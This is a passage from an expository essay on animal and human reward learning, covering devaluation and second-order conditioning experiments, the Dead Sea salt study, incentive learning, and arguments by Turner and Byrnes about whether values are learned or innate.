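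Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, used devaluation, which makes an outcome unattractive after training, to separate the two explanations. As Rigoli describes the experiment, rats first learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar with lithium chloride, which causes sickness and makes animals avoid what they have just consumed. Finally, the researchers gave the rats a lever that produced the cue. The rats pressed it, which they should not have done if they wanted the cue only as a means to sugar.

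The order of events matters because old habits can also survive devaluation. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats had long preferred a lever that delivered saccharin over one that delivered cocaine. Lithium chloride cut their saccharin intake from about 27 ml to about 4 ml, yet in a test without either reward they still pressed the saccharin lever more, mainly during the first minute. They could have been repeating a practised movement. Habit can't explain the behaviour of Parkinson and colleagues' rats, which learned to press for the cue after the sugar had become repellent, so the cue itself must have reinforced the pressing, as a reward normally does.

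Two later studies had similar results, though neither shows that devaluation has no effect. Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger (2010), in *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats*, briefly switched off the lights as the cue and tested devaluation in 27 rats. Rats that had come to find the food repellent did not press significantly less than the others (p = 0.11), but a test with so few rats could easily have missed a moderate reduction. The other study, by Kathryn Burke's group, also explains why the rats press.

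### General appeal and a particular food

A cue can attract an animal because it brings a particular food to mind, or because it has come to seem good in a general way. *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) describes a separate experiment for each possibility.

The first experiment resembled Parkinson and colleagues'. Eleven rats learned that a cue preceded flavoured sugar pellets, and some of them then became ill after eating the pellets in their home cages. In the test, the rats could press a lever or pull a chain. One action produced the food cue for one second, and the other produced a control cue. The rats worked more for the food cue, and devaluing the pellets made no significant difference, which supports the idea that the cue had general appeal.

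For the second experiment, Burke and colleagues needed a cue that brought a food to mind but had no general appeal. Five rats first learned that one light preceded, say, banana pellets and another preceded grape pellets. They liked both flavours equally. A different sound then accompanied each light, and both combinations led to banana pellets. The sound played with the banana light added no new information, while the one played with the grape light signalled a change of flavour but no change in how good the food was.

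The grape light already predicted something just as good as the banana pellet, so the sound should have gained no cached value, as in Kamin's blocking experiments. But the rats worked more for this sound than for the uninformative one, and about as much as for a light that had always predicted pellets. In a follow-up by the same laboratory, rats stopped working for a cue trained this way once the pellets were made repellent, so the cue had attracted them only as a means to a food they wanted.

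That follow-up also answers a doubt about the first experiment, that the rats might not have applied the lesson in the test chamber because they got sick in their home cages. Devaluation stopped the rats from working for the flavour cue, so they could carry the lesson over.

Burke and colleagues' results suggest that a normal cue for food has value both as a means to food and in itself. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* provides further evidence for this. It reports that some rats tend to approach the cue that predicts sugar, while others go to the place where the sugar will arrive. After the sugar becomes repellent, approach to the cue persists but approach to the food site declines.

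The two kinds of attraction also depend on partly different brain areas. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex still worked for an ordinary food cue, but not for the cue that signalled only a flavour. Rigoli infers that this region matters when an animal wants a cue as a means to something else, and that it probably does not store acquired incentives. Damage centred on the basolateral amygdala stopped rats working for cues altogether, although they still learned that a cue predicted food. Researchers have not yet shown where the brain stores the value of a cue that an animal seeks for its own sake.

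### Cues that never preceded food

Money and school grades are several steps removed from anything an innate circuit detects. Learned value would have to pass from cue to cue to explain why people value them. The simplest test of whether it can is second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains value by preceding another cue that already has it.

In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) tested whether rats would work for a cue of this kind. Fifteen rats learned over four days that one sound was followed by sugar pellets. The researchers then played a new sound before the familiar one 12 times, without food. Given two levers, the rats pressed more for the new sound than for a comparable sound that had preceded an unrewarded cue.

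Another 22 rats had the same training in the opposite order, as in Costa and colleagues' experiment, so the two sounds were paired before either was linked to food. These rats also checked the food port when they heard the first sound, but they would not press a lever to hear it. Knowing that the sound led to food was not enough to make the rats value it. The sound apparently had to precede something they already valued.

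This is good evidence that value can pass from one cue to the next, as it does in the temporal-difference rule. It fits less well with Burke and colleagues' finding that rats will work for a cue that brings a specific food to mind. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that their first sound failed because it had never directly preceded anything of value.

A cue that predicts food only through another cue may depend even less on the food than that other cue does. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* describes an experiment in which Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla devalued food after second-order conditioning. Rats then responded less to the first cue, which had preceded food, but the researchers did not see this effect on the second, which had preceded only the first. Rigoli cites a similar result from Rescorla and concludes that animals treat the first cue partly as a means to food and the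 second purely as an end. He also describes rats that learned to fear one cue because it preceded a shock and a second because it preceded the first. After the rats had experienced the first cue without shocks for long enough to stop fearing it, they still feared the second.

Rigoli's conclusion goes somewhat beyond these results. The experiments measured automatic responses to a cue, such as approaching the food cup, and no one has yet combined food devaluation with a test of whether rats will work for a second-order cue. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* notes that the second cue may simply have come to trigger a response, without the animal needing to want anything. It also cites studies with contrary findings. The evidence from people is also divided. *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* reports one study in which extinguishing the first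 cue left people's judgments about the second cue unchanged, and another in which it weakened the response to the second cue.

Learned aversions follow a similar pattern. Rats avoid pressing a lever that produces a cue for electric shock, and people in a gambling task avoided options that came with a cue for punishment. Rats also choose options that produce a signal that no shock is coming. Rigoli points out that researchers do not yet know whether rats want that signal for itself or for the safety it predicts.

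Extending the argument from lights and tones to human ideals takes a further step. Rigoli suggests that a man whose family approves when he attends religious services, wears traditional clothes and defers to his parents might infer that he values respect for tradition. He would then pursue it in situations where nobody had ever rewarded him for it. Rigoli presents this as speculation, and separately proposes that people adopt some ends by imitating others.

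### When the reward stops altogether

Devaluation tests show that a cue can stay appealing after the food it predicted has stopped being appealing. This is a weaker kind of independence than Allport had in mind, because the cue's value may just be out of date. The woman who sets off for the closed bakery is also acting on an outdated cached value, but we wouldn't conclude that she now values turning left for its own sake. A more informative test is whether the cue stays appealing after repeated disappointment.

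Rigoli reports that a conditioned reinforcer gradually stops motivating animals' choices when they repeatedly get it without any primary reward. The temporal-difference rule predicts this extinction. With α at 0.5, three unrewarded trials reduce a value of 1 to 0.125, as would three wasted trips to the closed bakery.

Shard theorists could answer that reward has trained a tendency into the actor, and that this tendency might remain after the critic has lowered its estimate. But in the actor-critic scheme, the same error, δ, updates both. Let p be the actor's preference for an action, a score that starts at 0 and changes by βδ each time the animal takes the action, where β is the actor's learning rate. The critic's value estimate, V, changes by αδ at the same times, so every change in p is β/α times the change in V.

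With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a run of rewarded trials that raises V from 0 to 1 also raises p from 0 to 0.4. When the reward stops, both decline together:

| Unrewarded trial | Prediction error δ | V afterwards | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

A smaller β would weaken the preference from the start, but would not make it last any longer relative to the value. A preference built into the actor is therefore not necessarily permanent.

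The metaphor fits REINFORCE, the simple algorithm described earlier, much better. REINFORCE multiplies each change by the reward itself. If collecting trash no longer earns a reward, the change is 0, and the robot's preference for trash stays where it was until some other action brings a reward. An animal that learns from prediction errors registers a missing reward as a disappointment, which weakens the preference. Conclusions about how durable values are in one kind of learner should not be applied to the other.

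The actor can still keep a preference after the critic has stopped predicting reward. Suppose the animal spends time in the same place without taking the action and learns that rewards no longer arrive there. V falls to 0, but p stays at 0.4 because the animal has not acted. When it does act, it expects nothing and gets nothing, so the error is 0 and the preference survives. This would be a habit without any expectation of reward, like a Sunday phone call that a man makes mainly because he always has.

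Some rats keep working for a cue for days without food. In the main experiment by Gerdjikov and colleagues, 36 rats that had experienced darkness paired with food could press one lever to turn off the lights or another that did nothing. They preferred the first lever in all four daily half-hour sessions. Rats that had previously experienced only the food or only the darkness showed no significant preference, so the effect depended on the pairing. It probably helped the effect last that only a third of the dark periods led to food during most of the training, which made the rats used to darkness without food, and that they received amphetamine on three of the four test days.

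A medium dose of amphetamine increased pressing for the cue on the first day. After that, no dose had a significant effect, although the preference for the cue persisted. Gerdjikov and colleagues suggest that two processes support the behaviour. One involves expecting food and depends on dopamine, and it may extinguish quickly, while a more habitual one lasts longer. They tried to confirm this with devaluation but could not. Even if they are right, the longer-lasting process looks less like wanting something than the other does.

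### Why values may persist all the same

People often keep caring about things for decades, perhaps partly because they seldom test their values. Under the temporal-difference rule, a cached value changes only when the person meets the situation it belongs to. Allport's banker does not go to sea, so he has no disappointing voyages to lower his estimate of it. His longing is therefore poor evidence for functional autonomy, because an ordinary cached value would also persist. A better test would be to send him back to sea for a year, without the pay and company he once enjoyed, and see whether he still loved it.

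Avoidance preserves fears even more effectively. A man who was bitten by a dog as a boy and has avoided dogs ever since never learns that most are harmless. Allport noted that a single frightening event can cause a lifelong phobia, and repeated the advice that drivers should drive again soon after an accident, before the fear becomes established.

Extinction is also less thorough than the arithmetic implies. A rat that has stopped responding to a cue in one chamber often responds to it again in another. Rigoli calls this reinstatement, though psychologists more often call it renewal. A response can also return after a delay, with no obvious change in the surroundings. Jeong and colleagues' mice resumed licking to a tone within a few trials of the sugar's return, so they too had retained something that their behaviour no longer showed. If values work this way, a woman who lost interest in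 painting at a hostile art school might regain it at home. But Rigoli notes that nobody has systematically studied whether conditioned reinforcers recover like this.

The learning rate α also affects how long a value lasts. With α fixed at 0.5, a value built over ten thousand rewarded trials falls as quickly as one built over ten, because both are already very close to 1. With α at 0.01, it takes about 207 unrewarded trials to bring a value down from 1 to 0.125, or four years at one a week. A learner that weighted all its experiences equally would be slower still, and a long history would make its values hard to change. After 1,000 rewarded trials, it would need 7,000 unrewarded ones to reach 0.125.

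Human values seem to behave somewhat like this. Rigoli cites a large body of research in which people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them as adults, although radical life changes can still alter them. He infers that adults may gain and lose acquired incentives less readily than younger people do. But adults also choose their friends and work, and they tend to choose people who reward what they already value. A woman who prizes honesty and has honest friends may keep that value because her learning has slowed or because her friends still reward it.

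Rigoli also suggests why evolution might have produced values that can drift from their original purpose. Planning every action as far as its eventual effect on food or safety would take far too much computation, much as a chess player cannot work through every possible game. Treating money as good in itself avoids that computation, and works as long as money usually leads to things the person needs. This explains why brains might treat some means as ends, but it also gives them a reason to stop when those means no longer lead to what the person needs.

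### Byrnes's continuing-reward rule

In May 2025, Steven Byrnes proposed a general rule that leaves little room for functional autonomy. He argued that if a person wants to do something, either doing it has regularly come within about a second before primary reward, and still does, or she is doing it to reach a further end she has in mind at the time. Someone who goes upstairs to fetch a sweater is thinking about the sweater, so climbing the stairs need not be rewarding. But people enjoy admiration without thinking about the long-term benefits of status, so Byrnes concludes that feeling admired must itself trigger primary reward.

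He bases the rule on his view of how credit assignment works in the brain rather than on a particular experiment. Extinction supports the general idea, because wants that no longer lead to reward tend to fade. Second-order conditioning is harder to reconcile with it. Sharpe and colleagues' rats pressed for a sound that had never come just before food. They do not seem to have been pressing as a means to food, since rats trained in the opposite order also knew that the sound implied food and did not press for it. The rule therefore looks too strict as a claim about everything an animal wants at a given moment. It is more plausible as a claim about wants that last, since a second-order cue that never leads to food should eventually lose its appeal.

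Byrnes also uses "primary reward" more broadly than most experimenters do. When someone questioned the rule, he explained that primary reward can depend on learned predictions of reactions such as disgust or physical arousal, but not on the learned estimate of how good something is. So a familiar food cue might trigger primary reward without any food, by exciting the rat. The rule would then fit the second-order experiment, but it would also be much harder to refute, because most things people care about excite them to some degree.

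Money fits Byrnes's rule fairly well when people think about what they will buy with it. The miser and the rich businessman who ruins his health for more are harder cases. Under the rule, a rising bank balance must still bring them something immediate, such as relief from worry or a thrill at winning. Ordinary temporal-difference learning could also explain their behaviour, because money has led to many good things and value can pass back to it through a chain of steps, even if a dinner it buys comes days after the pay. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought money was especially powerful because it accompanies so many kinds of reward, but according to Rigoli, experiments have given this idea only modest support. Testing the two explanations against each other would require a person who kept receiving money that could never buy anything or impress anyone. If temporal-difference learning is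 the explanation, the money's appeal should gradually fade, whereas under Byrnes's rule it could last if the growing number remained thrilling.

Parental love is a more serious test. A mother with a small child gets frequent and immediate rewards from his smiles and hugs, as the rule requires. The mother of a grown-up criminal in Allport's example gets few of these. If she spends her evenings writing to lawyers, her conscious aim is to get her son out of prison, but the rule must still explain why she wants him free. Byrnes could say that she feels relief whenever she imagines him safe, and that this relief is an innate response. Allport would say that her love no longer needs a reward. Her letters are consistent with both views. It would be strong evidence for Allport if a mother felt no relief or warmth at any thought of her son and still went on helping him for years without some other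 motive such as duty.

A lifelong hobby is easier for Byrnes to explain. Suppose a woman took up the piano at seven to please her teacher and still plays every day at seventy, though the teacher died long ago. The original reward is gone, but the music may be pleasant in itself, and there is always another piece to learn. Very young children are curious about new and surprising things even when they gain nothing else from them, which suggests that learning a new piece could be innately rewarding. This explanation fits Allport's concession that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. If her hearing got so bad that every note sounded wrong and she could no longer improve, Byrnes's rule predicts that she would gradually stop wanting to play, though she might still miss the way the piano used to sound.

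## When a bodily need changes a learned value at once

The rats in the devaluation experiments had to get sick before they turned against sugar, and the pianist would have to hear the wrong notes before she lost interest in playing. In both cases, new experience changes what they want. Hunger and thirst change it too, sometimes apparently without any new experience of the thing wanted. That is a problem for the idea that wanting reads out a stored value, because a stored value changes only when something updates it.

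### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They fitted 12 female rats with small tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rats then received a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, preceded a squirt of sugar solution, and a third preceded nothing. Pressing the levers did not change what the rats got.

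Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall when it appeared.

One night the researchers injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, two drugs that together mimic the brain signals of severe sodium shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had presumably never felt this state before. The next day the salt lever appeared again, but no salt followed. The first time they saw it, the rats approached within a few seconds and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had not tasted salt since the injections, and the solution had disgusted them every time they had tasted it. The change came at the first sight of the lever, after the appetite had had a night to develop.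 Some retellings wrongly place it almost immediately after the injections.

The rats showed no extra interest in the sugar lever and still ignored the third one, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable. Robinson and Berridge concede that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive, but that would not explain why only the salt lever became more attractive.

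Rats lick their paws and stick out their tongues when they taste something pleasant, and gape when they taste something nasty. More than 80 per cent of the rats made some of the pleasant movements at the salt lever before they had tasted salt again. Later that day the researchers resumed the squirts of salt, and the rats reacted mostly with pleasure. The lever became no more attractive afterwards, so tasting the salt does not seem to have added to its appeal.

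Five days later, when the rats had restored their sodium levels, the researchers showed them the lever again without salt. The rats were much less attracted to it and had moved partway back towards avoiding it. They had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the day they enjoyed it.

In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. In rats that saw the salt lever while short of sodium, Fos was about 1,700 per cent above normal in the front part of the nucleus accumbens shell and more than 450 per cent above normal in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Sodium shortage alone produced smaller increases in fewer areas. The groups were small, and the increase in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), although the paper's summary includes it among the results. Fos measurements also cannot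 show that this activity caused the rats to approach the lever.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that used tones instead of levers. The researchers recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. Before the injections, these neurons responded strongly only to the tone for sugar. Afterward, they responded to the tone for salt at least as strongly as to the tone for sugar, again before the rats had retasted salt. Because rats can't approach or nibble a tone as they can a lever, the neurons were probably not just responding to the rat's own approach.

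### "Wanting" and "liking"

Robinson and Berridge interpret the change as a surge of incentive salience, the quality that makes a cue or reward grab an animal's attention and draw the animal towards it. Berridge and his colleagues also call this "wanting", using quotation marks to distinguish it from considered desire, and contrast it with "liking", the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives.

The main evidence that "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately comes from an older paper, Berridge and Robinson (1998), *What is the role of dopamine in reward*. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment.) They destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in parts of rats' striatum. Rats with such damage can walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless someone feeds them. Yet their facial reactions to sugar and bitter quinine were normal,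 and they could still learn to dislike a taste that made them ill. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" but not for "liking" or for learning new likes and dislikes.

The conclusion about learning seems to conflict with the later laser experiments, in which bursts of dopamine made rats learn about a cue. But the two findings may involve different kinds of learning, since coming to find a taste disgusting is different from learning where to look for sucrose.

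Addiction may be the reverse case. Zhang and colleagues propose that repeated use of a drug makes dopamine systems overreact to cues for it. An addict may then feel strongly drawn to a drug that he no longer much enjoys and knows does him more harm than good. If so, incentive salience is a poor candidate for what a person cares about, because it can draw him towards something he would rather give up.

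The salt experiment does not separate "wanting" from "liking", because salt became both "wanted" and "liked". The result is therefore compatible with the theory of the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and this explains both the work done to get a reward and the emotion felt when it arrives.

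### What a stored value would have done

Suppose the salt solution is worth −1 to a rat with normal sodium levels and +1 to a rat that is short of sodium. By the end of training, the lever has a cached value of −1. The injections do not change this value, so the rat should still avoid the lever. If it then tasted the salt, the prediction error would be 1 − (−1) = 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the lever's value would rise to 0 after one taste and to 0.5 after a second.

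The alternative is to store what the lever predicts, and to multiply that prediction by what salt is worth at the moment.

| Moment | Single cached value | Predicted salt × its present worth |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | −1 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| First sight of the lever when short of sodium | −1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| After two tastes in that state | 0.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| First sight after sodium is restored | 0.5 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |

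The rats behaved much more like the right-hand column, though they did not fully return to avoiding the lever. The last row is less decisive than the second because a cached learner could treat the feeling of sodium shortage as part of the situation, and store one value for the lever with that feeling and another without it. But when the rats first saw the lever while short of sodium, they had never experienced the two together, so they could not have learned a value for the combination from experience.

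Zhang and colleagues represent the body's state with a factor, κ, which equals 1 if the state is the same as in training. For most changes of appetite, κ multiplies the learned value of the reward. In one of their simulations, a salt cue has a learned value of −1.3, and multiplying it by a κ of 5 would give −6.5, making the cue even more repulsive. For reversals, they instead add the logarithm of κ, about 1.6, which gives 0.3. Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the sign, but it would make the most disgusting of several salt solutions the most delicious, whereas addition keeps them in their original order.

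This description doesn't explain how the brain makes the change. A value of −1.3 could have come from salt or from quinine, but a shortage of sodium should raise the value only if it came from salt. The brain must therefore keep some record of which outcome the lever predicts, as well as how bad that outcome was.

The record could still be a cached one. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate value function for each kind of reward, using the ordinary temporal-difference rule. It then weights each by the current need and adds them up:

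V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

V₁ might be the amount of salt a cue predicts, and m₁ how much salt is currently worth to the rat. When the rat's body runs short of sodium, m₁ changes and so does the total, even though what the rat has learned stays the same. In simulations, this model reproduced the rats' switch, but standard temporal-difference learning did not. The model requires the brain to have a built-in channel for salt. The neural evidence for separate channels is thin so far. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in a single monkey and found that some responded more to cues for banana and others to cues for juice.

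So the salt experiment counts against a critic that stores a single value for each cue, whatever the body needs, but not against every kind of cached value. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with food. Feeding rats until they were full reduced the dopamine response to a food cue at once, before the cue and the unwanted food had occurred together again. But food is a less clean test than salt, because most animals have often eaten while nearly full and could have learned what that is like.

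### When animals have to find out for themselves

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In 1992 the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. As *Animal emotion* describes, he then made some of them hungry and tested them with the lever disconnected. The hungry rats pressed no more than the well-fed rats. Only rats that had already eaten the food while hungry pressed more, in line with its higher value. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

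Thirst gives a similar result. Balleine and Anthony Dickinson described an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they worked equally hard for both, as though they did not know that sugar water would relieve their thirst. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain.

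Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, reproduced incentive learning in mice. They trained the mice to press levers for sugar after two hours without food, and later tested them after 16 hours without food. Mice that had already tasted the sugar in the hungrier state pressed more than mice that had not (p = 0.03). Tasting it outside the training box had a similar effect, but spending time in the box without sugar did not.

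The researchers also suppressed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of some mice during the tasting session. The change in hunger still altered how eagerly these mice licked the sugar, but not how much they pressed for it the next day. Hunger had changed how good the sugar tasted, but the mice needed the orbitofrontal cortex to use that experience in a later choice.

Even the link between hunger and food may be partly learned. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) cites experiments in which food-deprived rat pups did not look for food unless they had eaten while deprived before. The same was true of thirsty pups and water. Sodium may therefore be unusual even among bodily needs, because a rat knows without experience that salt relieves the shortage.

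### Two attempts to reconcile the results

The kind of task must help explain the difference, even if rats know about salt and not about sugar water. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats with a new salt appetite failed to work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. In their own experiment, the lever was a Pavlovian cue, meaning that salt followed it whatever the rat did, while Balleine's rats had to act to get their food.

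Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that Pavlovian cues have their own form of model-based evaluation. The lever brings to mind the taste of salt, and the brain evaluates that taste according to the body's present state, m. In simplified form:

V(lever, m) = P(salt | lever) × r(salt, m)

The first term on the right is the learned probability that salt follows the lever, and the second is the value of salt in state m. A rat choosing whether to press a lever for sugar water may instead rely on its memory of how good the drink was, and that memory stays out of date until it drinks again. Dayan and Berridge also discuss the possibility that the rat works out the new value but is unsure of it. Old habits would then control its choice until tasting the drink resolved the uncertainty. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out a full algorithm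 for the Pavlovian calculation.

Steven Byrnes offers a different account in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, based on two kinds of learned prediction. The first kind estimates how good a thought or plan is overall, and corresponds roughly to the critic. The second kind predicts particular bodily events, such as a salty taste or nausea. These bodily predictions go to the Steering Subsystem, his name for the hypothalamus, brainstem and related areas, where innate circuits determine the response.

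A change in the body can alter behaviour in two ways. In the first, the general estimate takes feelings such as thirst into account, but only after the animal has learned from experience what they imply. Byrnes explains incentive learning this way. In the second, the learned prediction stays the same, but the innate circuits respond to it differently. The rat expects a salty taste whether or not it is short of sodium, but when it is short, an innate rule that salt is now good turns that expectation into a reason to approach.

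Byrnes suggests that the second pathway often fails because predictions of bodily events fade quickly with delay and distraction. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to a tray and push open a flap to get food. His 1992 results fit this suggestion well. When rats trained while hungry were tested while full, they kept pressing the lever but immediately stopped opening the flap, the action closer to the food.

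Dickinson had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon, and he felt sick only when he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit. In January 2026, Byrnes added that his own account was oversimplified. Once Dickinson had tasted the melon and gagged, just thinking about it would presumably have made him feel sick, so in people some of these bodily predictions must extend further than the delay theory implies.

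In 1983 Dickinson and a colleague found that rats with a new salt appetite pressed a lever more, even though they had always had to walk from it to the drink. This at first seems to contradict the theory, but rats whose lever had delivered plain water, while salt water came for free, pressed just as much. The amount of pressing depended on how much salt the rats had tasted in the cage. Byrnes infers that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that this excited them into doing whatever came to mind.

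Both accounts combine a learned prediction of salt with a fresh evaluation of it, but they disagree about what to call the evaluation. Byrnes objects to calling it model-based, because an innate rule about salt doesn't predict anything and has little in common with planning a route. A result that Dayan and Berridge cite gives him some support. Rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned about salt when they become short of salt, so the evaluation, at least in this case, doesn't need the part of the brain most involved in elaborate planning.

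### What is learned and what is innate

The rats had to learn that the lever meant salt, because no gene could have encoded that. It is much harder to explain how they could have learned that salt would now be good for them. Byrnes raises the possibility that they had occasionally been slightly short of sodium while growing up, had eaten slightly salty food then, and had generalised from that. He considers this less likely than an innate rule but worth checking. An innate rule would make biological sense, because sodium shortage can kill an animal before it finds a remedy by trial and error. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* notes that many species crave salt when deprived of it.

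Whether the taste of salt itself produces a reward signal also depends on the body's need for sodium. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, squirted salt solution into rats' mouths and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Salt evoked a burst of dopamine and eager behaviour only in rats that were short of sodium. In rats that got enough salt to meet the need, the dopamine response dropped abruptly just before they lost interest.

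This supports the view that innate evaluations continue to shape wants after learning. It is also hard to explain on the circuit version of "values are learned", because the lever had only ever led to disgust, so past reward could not have built a tendency to approach it. A shard theorist could reasonably reply that approaching salt when short of it is an innate reaction and not a shard, but that leaves some strong wants outside the theory. Balleine's experiments fit learned value better, because his rats worked for food according to what it had been like when they last ate it, even when their bodies now needed something else.

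Learned cues can also make people want more of something they have had enough of, even food, so present need does not fully control a cue's effect. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value*, an analysis of brain-imaging studies, cites experiments in which cues for M&Ms or cigarettes led people to consume more of them after they had eaten or smoked their fill.

Extending the salt result to friendship would require an internal state that varies, an innate rule about what relieves it, and learned predictions in a form that the rule can use. Loneliness might be such a state. A woman who has spent a month alone may look forward to a party that she would have avoided after a week of house guests. But she has been lonely before and knows that company helps, so a learned value could explain her eagerness equally well. A proper test would need a social appetite that the person has never felt before.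 Puberty is perhaps the closest case, since it can make kissing attractive to someone who used to find it revolting. But puberty takes years, and teenagers learn a great deal from one another in that time.

Justice fits the pattern less well. The body has no known supply of justice that can run low, and no sense organ detects it. The rats lost interest in salt once they had enough, but a woman who campaigns against employers who withhold wages usually still cares after she wins a case. According to a passage quoted in *Does Addiction Have A Subject?*, Berridge believes that abstract and cultural rewards draw on the same brain systems as food and drugs. Even if he is right, that would not make the evaluation of justice innate, because money also evokes dopamine signals and people have to learn its value.

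An innate rule could still be involved indirectly. The campaigner may have learned to expect gratitude from the workers she helps, and innate circuits may respond to that expectation as they do to the expectation of salt. A change in her bodily state might then alter how much the thought of gratitude moved her. If she kept campaigning just as hard when that thought no longer moved her, something else would have to be sustaining her concern for justice.

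## How much the innate reward system already specifies

Genes can make salt attractive fairly easily. Taste nerves run from the tongue to the same part of the brainstem in almost everyone, so an innate circuit there can respond to salt even if the person has never thought about it. But no sense organ detects justice, death or friendship. People learn those concepts, and shard theorists infer that innate reward is crude and that experience must supply most of what values are about.

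### A concept has no fixed address

Turner argued for this in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, published in July 2022, two months before the main essay on shard theory. His main example is the fear of death. To build a circuit that produces fear whenever a person thinks about death, genes would have to connect it to the neurons that represent death. But each brain forms that concept from its own experience, and nothing in the genome determines which neurons will represent it. Turner compares this with an engineer who wants an artificial network to value trees, but can't tell before training which parts of the network will represent them.

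The same reasoning applies to thoughts about one's family, an unfaithful partner or a person of higher status. It doesn't apply to raw sensation, because signals from the eyes and ears enter the brain by fixed routes. Turner thinks genes could build a rough detector for cute faces near the start of the visual pathway and connect it to reward.

An innate circuit could detect a learned concept by checking one place in the brain if learning put that concept in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner argues that such a circuit doesn't explain why people care about others. People blind from birth use their visual areas for other things, so their concept of a person presumably forms somewhere else. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss it, yet blind people care about others just as sighted people do. So either no such circuit exists or it isn't what makes people care.

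This is a good argument against a fixed location, but it leaves open other ways for genes to specify a concept. Turner at first put the chance that the genome has direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at less than 4 per cent. He raised it to about 8 per cent after a conversation with another alignment researcher, Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of an old dispute over whether chicks' pecking is innate. Konrad Lorenz thought it was, but Daniel Lehrman replied that other research had traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. The dispute shows how easily people call a behaviour innate without studying how it develops, but it's weak evidence for a particular percentage.

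### Learning from scratch

Turner's argument is easiest to accept if the cortex starts out without any useful content. Byrnes defends that view in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026). A brain region learns from scratch if its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only as it learns. Byrnes thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum all learn this way, and he defines them broadly enough to include the hippocampus and amygdala. These regions make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume. The main exceptions are the hypothalamus and brainstem, which work from birth and which he calls the Steering Subsystem.

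A brain that learns from scratch can still have a lot of innate structure. Genes supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between regions, and settings such as the learning rate, which can differ between regions and change with age. Learning can even produce behaviour that most people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird born with a brainstem that can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird learns to sing such a song by trial and error.

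Some of his evidence comes from newborns. If the cortex is useless at birth, other regions must control whatever a newborn does well, and several developmental researchers think the brainstem does. In 2023 Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued that the cortex gradually gains control of the eyes, face, head and limbs over the first year and beyond. But infants are hard to study. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Abilities seen at three months may also be learned, because an infant that age has already been awake for about four million seconds.

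Byrnes also points to the similarity of the cortex across areas. Some areas handle vision and others language or planning, but one learning method could produce these differences if each area receives different inputs. He acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is.

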